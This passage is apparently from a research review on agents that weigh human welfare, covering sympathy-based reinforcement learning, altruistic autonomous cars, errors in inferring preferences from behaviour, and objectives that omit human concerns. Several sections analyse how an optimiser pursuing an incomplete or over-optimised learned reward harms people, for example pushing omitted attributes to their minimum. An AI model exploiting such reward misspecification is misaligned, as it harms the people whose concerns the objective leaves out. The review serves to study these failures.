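Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain a realistic list of value functions. They mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing, and warn that an agent with the wrong list may seem to protect people's wellbeing when it does not. In their 2024 follow-up, which has no new experiments, they apply the formulas to a robot chef in a shared student kitchen and suggest ways to handle disagreement, such as giving larger coefficients to whoever would be worst off, or holding a vote within each group.

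### Inferring the other agent's rewards

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had the learner estimate the other agent's rewards while sharing a world with it. The learner fits a Q-function that predicts the other's actions, using the noisily rational model, and turns it into rewards with the same backwards calculation as EMOTE. It then trains on

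β·(own reward) + (1 − β)·L·(other's inferred reward)

where L rescales the inferred reward weights so that their absolute values add up to the same total as the learner's own. The weight on the other is w = 1 − β, and it changes with the situation:

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−c·ρ))

The quantity ρ is how much better the next state is for the other agent than for the learner, divided by the largest such gap among the states the learner could have moved to. When the other agent is about to do much better than the learner, ρ approaches 1 and the learner becomes more selfish; when the other is about to do much worse, ρ approaches −1 and the learner becomes more considerate. The parameter c sets how sharply the weight responds to ρ, and at c = 0 the weight is always 0.5.

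In this design, an error in the human model affects the objective twice, through the inferred reward and through the weight. Even an error that is the same in every outcome, which would be harmless if the weight were fixed, can change the weight. Suppose c = 1 and the learner has two actions, one with a gap of −10 and one with a gap of +10. The weights on the other agent are 0.73 and 0.27. If the learner overestimates the other agent's prospects by 100 in both cases, the gaps become 90 and 110 and the weights become 0.31 and 0.27, so a person who only appears well off gets less consideration. The earlier bound on harm does not apply here, because its proof needs one weight for all outcomes.

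The first test was a version of Pacman with a single ghost. The learner, Pacman, earned 10 points per pellet and 100 for winning, and lost 500 if the ghost killed it. It could also earn 50 by harming the ghost after eating a power pellet. With c = 1, Pacman harmed the ghost less often than a selfish learner and won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that always avoiding the ghost is an easier policy to learn. Pacman inferred that being harmed was worth −290 to the ghost in the smallest maze and −150 in the next. It put each ordinary step at −257 and −224, which is almost as bad as being harmed in the smallest maze and worse in the next. The ghost followed a hand-written rule (chase Pacman 80% of the time, otherwise move at random), so there is no true reward to compare these estimates with.

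The weight β moved in the intended direction, averaging 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pacman killed. By the formula, β cannot exceed 0.73 at c = 1 if the learner predicts the next states correctly, so its predictions were probably wrong in the second case.

In the other test, both agents collected pellets, and only the learner could open a door, at a penalty of 1 point. The door blocked the other agent from all of its pellets in one layout and from only one pellet in a second. A selfish learner had no reason to open the door. The sympathetic learner opened it in both layouts, a little less often in the second, and still finished its own task.

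The inferred value of the door was 10.8 in the first layout and −2.3 in the second, although opening it helped the other agent in both. Senadeera and colleagues attribute the difference to delay, since the other agent might be far away when the door opened in the second layout. The two values also aren't directly comparable, because the door counted only at the moment of opening in the first layout but for as long as it stayed open in the second. The second estimate may therefore include part of the penalty for passing time. The learner still opened the door in the second layout because it had inferred a positive value, 3.2, for the pellets the other agent ate. Errors or oddities in a reward function that offset each other in one layout may not do so in another.

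The learner also inferred that eating its own pellets was bad for the other agent, estimating the effect at −1.7 per pellet in the first layout and −3.3 in the second. This may be correct. Each episode ended when the learner had eaten all of its pellets, so each one it ate left the other agent less time to collect its own. If so, a considerate learner should eat its pellets slowly.

However, the numbers may not reflect this, because the fit uses only the other agent's choices among its own actions, and that agent never chose whether the learner ate a pellet. Adding a different constant to its Q-values in each state would leave the predicted choices unchanged but could change the inferred value of the learner's pellets, even its sign. In games that ended the same way, EMOTE usually translated the learner's pellets into bare floor, which implies that the other agent was indifferent to them.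 This is also weak evidence, because EMOTE translates what an agent sees and could easily miss the effect of a deadline. Letting the other agent continue after the learner finished would help settle the question, but both layouts in the 2022 paper ended the episode in the same way.

Whether the −3.3 is real affects how to interpret one of Senadeera and colleagues' results. When they raised c in the door worlds, the learner opened the door more often but won less. They attribute this partly to the negative value of the learner's pellets in the second layout, and the formula supports that explanation. Ignoring step penalties, eating a pellet gives the learner 10β − 3.3(1 − β), which is negative when β is below 0.25. At c = 1, β should stay above 0.27, so eating always gives a positive reward. At c = 3, β can fall to 0.05, where eating pellets reduces the learner's reward even though it is the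 learner's own task. The learner is making a sacrifice for the other agent if the −3.3 is real, but if it is an artefact, the learner loses and neither agent gains. In Pacman, changing c made little difference except at c = 0.

The later EMOTE paper tested the sympathy framework again in new versions of these worlds, where the learner opened the door by stepping on a button. When the door blocked only one pellet, the learner using the sympathy framework opened it in 17% of games, compared with 9% for a selfish learner. Senadeera and colleagues say the sympathetic learner had "wrongly inferred" a negative reward for opening the door. Learners using the two versions of EMOTE opened it in 40% and 38% of games.

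More accurate values did not always produce more help. The same paper also tested a learner with a hand-written translation that swapped the two agents' pellets and hid the button, which the other agent could not use. This learner's estimate of a pellet's value to the other agent was the closest to the value it placed on its own pellets, yet it opened the door in only 19% of games. EMOTE sometimes translated the button into a pellet, because the other agent headed towards the nearby door much as the learner headed towards its own pellets. This mistake gives the learner an extra reason to go to the button, so it may partly explain why EMOTE opened the door more often, though the reported ranges overlap.

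### Cars that give weight to other drivers

Research on self-driving cars borrows a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*, the importance that someone attaches to other people's outcomes relative to their own. It appears as an angle φ:

reward = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (others' reward)

An agent with an angle φ of 0° is selfish, and one with an angle of 90° is wholly altruistic. The equivalent weight w satisfies w/(1 − w) = tan φ, so 45° corresponds to w = 0.5.

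In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained autonomous cars on a simulated motorway where another vehicle needed to merge. One car giving way was not enough, so several had to coordinate. Each car's reward had separate weights for its own driving, the other autonomous cars and the human drivers. The human part combined a bonus for a successful merge with a measure such as each driver's speed, divided by a function of distance. A human-driven vehicle usually failed to merge when the cars were selfish, but usually succeeded when they gave weight to both the other autonomous cars and the human drivers.

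More altruism helped only up to a point, beyond which the traffic as a whole did worse. Strongly and weakly sympathetic cars both let the merging vehicle in, but the strongly sympathetic ones braked and held back the traffic behind them until it had merged, while the weakly sympathetic ones braked briefly and then drove past. One possible cause of the decline is that very altruistic cars failed to learn basic driving, as Toghi and colleagues had predicted they might. Another is that the human term gives less weight to distant drivers, so a queue forming further back counts for little.

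The human term in these systems is an assumption about what drivers want. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that one driver can infer another's interest in safety and comfort but generally cannot observe where they are trying to go, so concern for others can realistically cover only safety and comfort. By that standard, the merging bonus gives the cars information they would often lack on a real road. The same paper objects to the single angle because it does not distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone, including themselves.

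More recent work still uses a fixed weight but applies it to other driving problems. *Learn2Drive* (2025) uses social value orientation in neural-network control of individual cars. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) studies congestion at a bottleneck, where autonomous cars weigh their own delay against the delay they cause to others. It also gives the human drivers a range of orientations instead of assuming they are all selfish.

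In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers choosing routes through a small Hungarian town, then replaced 377 of them with autonomous cars. They trained the cars with six different rewards. The table gives the change in travel time under three of these rewards, compared with all-human traffic.

| Cars' objective | Cars' travel time | Human drivers' travel time | Everyone's travel time |
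|---|---|---|---|
| Own time only | 4.57% shorter | 0.70% longer | 0.96% shorter |
| Half own time, half everyone's average | 4.21% shorter | 0.66% longer | 0.87% shorter |
| Everyone's average only | 23.06% longer | 0.27% shorter | 7.06% longer |

When the cars put half the weight on everyone's average, the human drivers' result was 0.04 percentage points better than with selfish cars, a difference that means little across three runs. When the cars put all the weight on everyone's average, the human drivers' result improved by almost a full percentage point, but the cars did far worse. Everyone's average was also worse than with selfish cars, so the cars failed at their own objective.

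The simulator gave the cars actual travel times, so a wrong idea of what drivers want cannot explain this. Akman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour was hard to learn in their set-up. The reward also covered only traffic within five minutes of a car's start, so it missed delays that appeared later.

### Weights that depend on the other agent

All of these car systems fix the weight before training. The sympathy framework adjusts it according to who is faring worse. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) base it on who has been useful to the agent. They tested their system, LASE, in games where agents can cooperate or exploit one another, and mention driving only as a possible application.

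A LASE agent gives away part of its reward at each step. To set agent j's share, it takes the value *to itself* of everyone's latest actions and subtracts the value it would have expected given its prediction of j's behaviour. It then divides the difference by the product of the number of other agents and the gap in value to itself between j's best and worst possible actions. If the result is negative, j gets nothing.

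In Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, one of four agents did all the cleaning and collected no apples, and the other three sent it the largest gifts. When a single LASE agent played with programmed partners, it gave more to a partner that always cleaned than to one that never did.

This protects the agent from exploitation but serves the recipient poorly. The recipient's welfare never enters the giver's objective, so LASE has no real counterpart to Û_H. A sleeping resident does nothing for the delivery robot and would receive nothing from it, however much the noise bothers them. The sympathy framework would give more weight to a resident who was faring badly, if its estimates were right.

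An agent can also keep the weight it gives the human's utility fixed and update its model of the human. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a car joining a motorway speeds up to enter a gap, but the driver behind the gap accelerates instead of yielding. The car revises its estimate of that driver's style and merges in front of a more cautious driver further back.

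### Experiments that changed the model on purpose

Most of these studies vary the weight, the estimation method or the environment, but do not put a known error into the agent's model of others. Kong and colleagues did so in one comparison, replacing LASE's predictions of the other players with the assumption that every action was equally likely. The average share given to others rose in all four games, for example from 0.22 to 0.34 in a coin-collecting game and from 0.35 to 0.46 in Cleanup. An agent that expects its partners to act at random finds ordinary cooperation better than it expected and rewards it. Overall performance fell only slightly.

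Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, tested how well altruistic cars adapted to aggressive, moderate and conservative drivers. They defined these types by settings such as the gap a driver leaves to the car in front, which was half a second for an aggressive driver and three seconds for a conservative one. They measured adaptation with a score that combined crashes and distance travelled. Such tests are useful because drivers may change their behaviour around autonomous cars. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that a model of drivers built from roads without autonomous cars may stop being valid once people meet such cars.

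Both studies changed how the others act, or how the agent expects them to act, but neither gave the agent a false account of what the others want. Valiente and colleagues compared only two weights, a selfish one and one they had tuned for the best results, so they could not test whether a mismatch does more damage as the weight rises.

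## Errors in inferring what a person wants from what they do

Because a robot infers preferences through its behaviour model, anything the model gets wrong about how people act can end up in the preferences.

Suppose some of the parcels are for the resident, and the robot can bring each one to their desk at once or in the evening. Opening a parcel at once gives the resident 2 points of pleasure, but the interruption causes extra work that night, which takes away 5 points. Immediate delivery is therefore worth 2 − 5 = −3, and waiting is worth 0. But in the moment, the resident weighs the night's work at only a fifth of its true importance, so immediate delivery feels worth 2 − 1 = 1. With β = 1, they ask for immediate delivery 73% of the time.

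The robot's behaviour model allows for random slips but not for short-sightedness, so from the 73% it infers that immediate delivery is worth +1. If the robot loses half a point of its own reward by delivering immediately, the threshold weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. Below that, the robot waits until evening, as a selfish robot would, and the resident loses nothing. Above it, the robot removes the resident's random slips but keeps their systematic mistake, so it brings every parcel at once and the resident loses 3 points each time. If the robot had followed requests instead, the resident would have lost 2.2 points on average, because the slips sometimes led them to choose the evening.

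Watching more of these choices would not expose the error, because an unbiased resident who really gained 1 point from immediate delivery would make the same requests at the same rate. Favouring simple explanations does not help either. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner biased towards joint simplicity cannot recover both a reward function and a behaviour model from a single data set.

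### How a small model error affects the inferred reward

The resident's bias is large, but Hong and colleagues studied what happens when the behaviour model is nearly right. Their robot chooses the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most probable under its model. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the model's predictions.

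Their first theorem applies to any problem with a continuous range of actions, any behaviour model and any data set. It shows that there is always a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose preferences the robot gets badly wrong.

The example amounts to a person setting a dial between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low settings and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The robot sees one setting, 1, and infers that θ is about 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more drawn to a minute range of settings around 1 than the model assumes. The range is so narrow that they almost never land in it, so their behaviour barely differs from what the model predicts. Yet 1 is among their most likely exact settings, so the true θ may be close to 0. The general proof puts a similar spike in probability around every action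 in the data set.

The theorem states that the squared error exceeds half of its largest possible value. That constant looks too high, because a robot whose estimate lies in the middle of the range can be wrong by at most half the range, so its squared error is at most a quarter of the largest possible value. The conclusion still holds with the smaller constant. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, since the person's quirks must coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

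Their second theorem gives a guarantee under two assumptions. One is that a single θ fits the data best under the true behaviour model. The other, strong log-concavity, is that the log-probability of each action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at no less than some rate c. The expected squared reward error is then at most 2/c times the model error, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. With plentiful data, the reasoning is short:

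1. Call the model error d, measured at the person's true θ. No model can predict the person better than the truth does, so the robot's best-fitting θ can beat the true θ by at most d.
2. Log-concavity means that a θ at distance x from the best fit must fit worse by at least cx²/2.
3. So cx²/2 ≤ d, which gives x² ≤ 2d/c.

The bound is linear in the squared distance, so halving the allowed distance requires reducing the model error to a quarter. With c = 1, for example, a model error of 0.02 allows a distance of 0.2.

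Log-concavity roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best for θ from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, but not in between. The bound can also be too loose to use. For a person who discounts the future more steeply than the model assumes, Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the model error proportional to the gap between the two discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, that limit is 500, which rules out almost nothing.

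The errors were much smaller in their experiments. Some experiments used grid worlds with patches of lava, a distant goal, and a nearer but less valuable stopping place. The simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated their chance of slipping, and the robot had to infer the value of the goal. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad. Throughout, small errors in the robot's model of the person came with small errors in the reward it inferred.

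Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then moved the robot's model step by step from near-perfect play towards that policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the model improved. This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number, and this way of improving its model requires researchers to already have an accurate model of people.

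### What the standard behaviour models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors each common behaviour model can tolerate, given unlimited data. Their looser standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. Causal entropy maximisation, the third model in the table, describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random.

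| Behaviour model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | none | none |
| Noisily rational | any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong β |
| Causal entropy maximisation | no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness |

A robot that optimises only the resident's utility (w = 1) needs to infer only which policies are best for them. The noisily rational model does well by this looser standard, but it fails when the resident is short-sighted, because they usually choose the worse option. A robot with a mixed objective often chooses the resident's second or third choice, so it must also infer how the resident ranks the options and how much better one is than another. A wrong value of β, the model's rationality parameter, preserves the ranking but changes the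 scale of the inferred utility, which changes the effective weight that utility gets in the robot's objective.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose the robot assumes that the resident multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. It considers a reward function that gives 90 points for entering the kitchen, takes away 10 for each step spent staying there, and takes away 100 for leaving. At 0.9, entering and leaving on the next step is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. Longer visits also total 0, so the robot can't distinguish someone with this reward from someone who doesn't care about the kitchen. If 0.9 is correct, it doesn't need to. But if the true factor is 0.95, the quick visit loses 5 points. If all these rewards were a hundred times larger, it would lose 500, so having *nearly* the right discount factor doesn't limit the loss.

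Wrong beliefs about what actions lead to (wrong dynamics) cause the same problem. If a robot thinks a button has two equally likely results, it can't distinguish a person who is indifferent to both from one who values them at +10 and −10. If the real odds are 60 to 40 in favour of the +10 result, pressing the button is worth 2 points to the second person.

In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to similar policies. In 2024 they tested this using a measure of distance between rewards, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. They found that if the robot has the discount factor or the dynamics even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. They also proved that small changes in observed behaviour can imply very different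 rewards, whichever continuous behaviour model the robot uses.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in practice, and for using squared distance, by which two opposite rewards can be very close if both are small. For a robot with a mixed objective, however, this closeness is informative. If the robot wrongly believes that the resident prefers one shelf by 0.01 points, when the resident prefers the other by the same amount, the resident loses 0.01 points at most, and the robot won't act on the belief if doing so would noticeably set back its own goal. Under Skalse and Abate's measure, which doesn't take the size of the rewards into account, this could be the worst possible error.

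The two sets of results are compatible. The failures over discounting and dynamics arise only when the robot considers a wide range of candidate rewards, including the kitchen reward above. Skalse and Abate note that some of these failures disappear when the range is narrower. Hong and colleagues varied a single number in their experiments, which left little room for such confusions. Narrowing the range helps only if it still includes the true reward, and the robot's candidate rewards may leave out a feature the person cares about.

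### Options the person never considered

A choice reveals a preference only in relation to the alternatives. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

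Suppose the cheap packet is worth 3 points more to the shopper than the other one. The robot considers this hypothesis and the hypothesis that the other packet is worth 3 points more, with β = 1. Each purchase multiplies the odds of the wrong hypothesis by about 20, so after three purchases the odds are about 8,000 to 1 in its favour. A robot that knew the shopper had seen only one packet would learn nothing from the purchases. The mistaken robot, at w = 0.5, would give up as many as 3 points of its own reward to get the shopper the packet they like less.

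Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava to a robot, and gave the robot various false assumptions about which routes the person could have shown it. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every type of error, because the robot often ended up with the same plan as one that knew those options.

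The exceptions were sometimes severe. When the best route was unavailable to the person, and the person's and robot's lists each contained routes missing from the other, regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7. In one such case, the person had two routes, both bad, and showed the slightly better one. The robot's list left out the other bad route but included several good ones, so the person's choice looked like the worst available and the robot inferred that they wanted a long walk through lava.

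Some errors cancel out on average. Suppose a person would make the same choice from their real list of options as from the list the robot assumes they have. Swapping the two lists then turns a loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming people consider too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst type of error rarer. The advice depends on people noticing the best option. The peanut robot went wrong by assuming too many options. So did a robot in another of their experiments, where the person considered only routes ending at the goal and so overlooked one that avoided the lava altogether.

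### Mistaking teaching for ordinary action

People may act differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of someone walking past a lawn. If walking on the grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who simply acts on their preferences, is equally likely to use the grass or the path. A *pedagogic* person, who is trying to teach the robot, walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic therefore treats a walk along the path as strong evidence that the grass is off limits, which is a mistake if the person was literal.

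They proved that assuming a literal person is safer when the human and robot share a payoff. Each step follows from how they define the players:

1. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal robot, because its policy is the best response to teaching.
2. The literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the teacher adapts to that robot.
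3. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic robot, because its policy is the best response to literal behaviour.

The literal robot's two results fall between the pedagogic robot's best and worst. A designer who is confident that people will teach might still choose the pedagogic robot. The shared payoff can be reward (the case w = 1) or the accuracy of the robot's inference, which matters for Û_H at any weight.

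Milli and Dragan then used data from sixty people who moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty. In one condition, people earned only their own points. In the other, they also earned the points a learner scored after watching them. The literal robot identified the penalised colours more accurately in both conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant when people were trying to teach.

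One reason is that people teach inconsistently. Only 70% of the people trying to teach fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% but was still higher than the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

Giving the robot a model that predicted people better did not help. This can happen because correcting one error can make an inference worse if that error was offsetting another. Milli and Dragan illustrate this with a small constructed data set, which we can recast as a robot guessing whether people want tea or coffee. Of three people who want tea, two point at the teapot and one shrugs. Of six who want coffee, four point at the coffee machine and two shrug. In an accurate model, a third of each group shrugs. The robot initially assumes that tea and coffee are equally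 likely, so after a shrug it remains undecided. In a less accurate model, a third of tea drinkers still shrug but two thirds of coffee drinkers do, so a shrug makes the robot two-thirds confident of coffee, which is correct for this group. The error in the second model offsets the robot's false assumption that the two drinks are equally popular.

### A person with a wrong picture of the task

A robot can also misread what a person wants because the person is wrong about what the robot's actions will do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has confused the switches. The supervisor rewards pressing the switch they believe is safe, so a robot that maximises this reward ends up in the unsafe state.

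Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that there can be no reward that the supervisor would accept and that also produces the result the supervisor wants. They conclude that looking for a single "true" reward makes no sense in such cases. The proof relies on the rewards in the example being tied to pressing switches, since the robot cannot act after reaching either end state. If the supervisor could reward the safe state directly, the same reward would work despite the confusion. This is a reason to ask people about outcomes when they may misunderstand the controls.

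Their own method infers which states the person expects the robot to reach or avoid. It finds the best plans under the person's mistaken model of the task, then treats states that all of these plans visit as possible goals and states that none of them visit as possibly forbidden. The robot looks for a plan that works in the actual task and satisfies all of these possible expectations, and asks the person about any that prevent it from finding one. On grids of up to 12 by 12 squares, the average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.3. A simplified version of an older method, which asks no questions, usually violated at least one expectation.

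The method requires the robot to know the person's mistaken beliefs, and in the tests the simulated person always answered its questions correctly. A robot with a wrong model of those beliefs could rule out the person's real goal before asking any questions. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites work by Gong and Zhang that infers a person's reward together with their beliefs about the dynamics, which again raises the difficulty of learning both from the same behaviour.

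### Whether better human models are enough

Steinhardt and Evans argued in 2017 that a model can predict a person's actions well and still be wrong about what they want. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be more accurate, but a minor flaw elsewhere in it could bring its accuracy below 99%. A designer who picks the more accurate model would then get the person's preferences wrong, and a robot using that model would predict that the person would ignore a shortcut to the goal.

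More varied data may not help. Steinhardt and Evans also give the example of Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well, even in hypothetical situations. They mention a proposal to rely on choices people make after reflection, for instance after consulting experts or trying the options, but say this is hard to turn into a safe and practical algorithm.

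Hong and colleagues are more hopeful and conclude that refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward, but their theorem shows only that a better model lowers an upper bound on the error. The error itself can still rise while staying below that bound, as with the tea drinkers. There is still a good case for better models. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in 2021 that a robot that correctly models a person's irrationality can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one.

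Much of the disagreement depends on which model error we can measure. Hong and colleagues' bound uses the error at the person's *true* preferences. For the short-sighted resident, immediate delivery is truly worth −3. At that value, the robot's model predicts that the resident will request it 5% of the time, but the actual rate is 73%. The model error is therefore large, and the bound guarantees little. But the designer sees the model's predictions at the *inferred* value of +1, where they match the requests perfectly. Measuring the error at the true preferences requires some independent knowledge of what people want. Milli and Dragan had this because the experiment paid participants for known goals. Designers could use similar tasks to test a behaviour model, although people may not make the same mistakes at home as in a game.

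Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, writes that she once worried that a robot told to clean a room would not account for people wanting to keep a carefully built house of cards. Modern language models have this knowledge, but it is hard to get into the objective because developers still train on human feedback, and people may approve of an answer that feeds an addiction they want to escape. Asking the model what people want is promising but unreliable. In one of Dragan's examples, a model reversed its answer to a moral question when the prompt no longer asked for an explanation. Dragan adds that keeping a model uncertain about the reward helps with misleading coincidences in the training data, but not with systematically biased feedback.

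Optimising a learned reward makes its errors matter more. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a blend of what people would accept and a spurious feature. Suppose people would accept answer A 90% of the time and answer B 50%, but only B has the spurious feature. If the reward gives acceptance a weight of 0.6 and the feature a weight of 0.4, A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.70. A model that gives each answer half the time has an acceptance rate of 70%, but the rate falls towards 50% as the model optimises this reward harder.

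Recent work mostly corrects one kind of human error at a time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, so the robot can learn from someone who is still improving at a task. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* adjusts β to the context and response, so that judgements likely to be biased get less weight. If the delivery robot set β close to zero for requests made during working hours, it would stop inferring from them that the resident benefits from immediate delivery. It would still need other evidence, such as how late the resident worked that night, to learn that immediate delivery harms them.

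## Human concerns that the model leaves out

A robot that underestimates how much the resident minds something will still give up a little elsewhere to avoid it. If the robot's model omits the concern altogether, the robot gives it no weight and will sacrifice it completely for the smallest gain in anything the model includes.

Suppose the flat has 12 square metres of open floor and the robot can move the furniture. The resident uses x₁ square metres for work, x₂ for cooking and x₃ for the baby to play in. Their welfare is √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃, so each extra square metre for a use adds less than the last. Welfare is highest, at 6, when each use gets 4 square metres. If the robot serves only the resident (w = 1) but its model leaves out the baby, it maximises √x₁ + √x₂ and changes the areas from 4, 4 and 4 to 6, 6 and 0. Its estimate of the resident's welfare rises from 4 to 4.9, while their true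 welfare falls from 6 to 4.9.

Other robots might include the play area but give it only a fraction of its true importance. The table shows how much welfare the resident loses, first with the square roots and then with natural logarithms instead.

| Importance given to the play area | Loss with square roots | Loss with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| A tenth | 0.87 | 1.23 |
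| A hundredth | 1.08 | 3.40 |
| None (left out) | 1.10 | no limit |

With square-root utility, leaving the play area out of the model reduces the resident's utility nearly five times as much as halving its importance. Logarithmic utility suits something a person can't do without. Any underestimate of its importance then causes a finite loss, but the loss from leaving it out is unbounded because ln x₃ falls without limit as the area shrinks to nothing. No finite ε covers such an error, so the earlier bound doesn't limit the harm.

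### When an own goal makes the omission worse

Now suppose the robot can also stack parcels on this floor, and each square metre of parcels adds 1 point to U_A. With the square roots, this doesn't affect the baby, because maximising the human term already leaves no play area. Parcels can take space only from the desk and the kitchen.

The robot's own goal makes the omission more harmful when the human term alone would have left the play area untouched. Suppose work and cooking each gain nothing from more than 4 square metres. At w = 1, the robot leaves the remaining 4 to the baby, so welfare stays at 6. At w = 0.99, it covers them with parcels and welfare falls to 4, because its objective counts the parcels but not the baby. If the model included the play area, the robot would keep parcels off it at any weight above 0.8. The last square metre of a 4-metre area is worth about 0.25 to the resident.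 At w = 0.8, the human term has four times the weight of the robot's own goal, so that value equals the one point the robot would get for covering the metre with parcels. Researchers disagree about what a powerful agent's slight concern for humans would cover, but giving that concern a high weight does not protect whatever it leaves out.

The robot's own goal also affects how well the resident would do with a purely selfish robot. If parcels never go on this floor, a selfish robot has no reason to move the furniture, and the resident's welfare stays at 6. In the original example, giving the human term any weight above 0 then lowers it by 1.1 points. If parcels do compete for the floor, a selfish robot covers all of it and welfare falls to 0, so even a human term that omits the baby is an improvement. An incomplete human term is therefore most likely to do net harm when the agent's own goal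 gives it little reason to interfere with the things the person values.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. Their robot has no goal of its own, so the results concern w = 1. The human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A resource constraint prevents them all from increasing indefinitely, and each attribute has a minimum. The human gives the robot an objective that includes only J < L of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to increase that objective.

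If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the robot's objective omits ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. The minimum may be tolerable, as it is in the square-root example.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the human's utility below any level u, however low, provided some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every u, the feasible states worth at least u to the human form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The converse also holds, so if the condition fails, some incomplete objective and some path of optimisation avoid this outcome. The flat with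 logarithms meets the condition if we measure each attribute as the logarithm of its area, because no area can exceed 12 square metres and none can shrink towards zero without making the total utility very low.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises it, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. The fall has a limit in this example because pushing diversity below zero would also use up resources, since its square is positive. A system that weights revenue and engagement quality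 equally therefore stops at about 7.1 for each and zero for the others, giving a total of 14.1 out of a possible 20.

### Holding everything else still

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that its objective leaves out. Any gain on the objective then benefits the human, as long as the objective values the included attributes correctly given the current levels of the others. In the flat, the play area would stay at 4 square metres and the robot could not improve anything.

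This rule is hard to follow because the robot must leave unchanged many things that nobody has listed for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that early attempts instead restrict changes to the world as a whole, and they expect this to remain hard to do reliably. The rule can also block improvements. If the flat starts with 2 square metres each for work and cooking and 8 for play, welfare is 5.66. Moving 4 square metres from play and splitting them equally between work and cooking would raise welfare to 6, but the robot is not allowed to do this. If the robot has a mixed objective, the rule must also restrict how it pursues its own goal, or parcels will take up the play area anyway.

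### Letting the human update the objective

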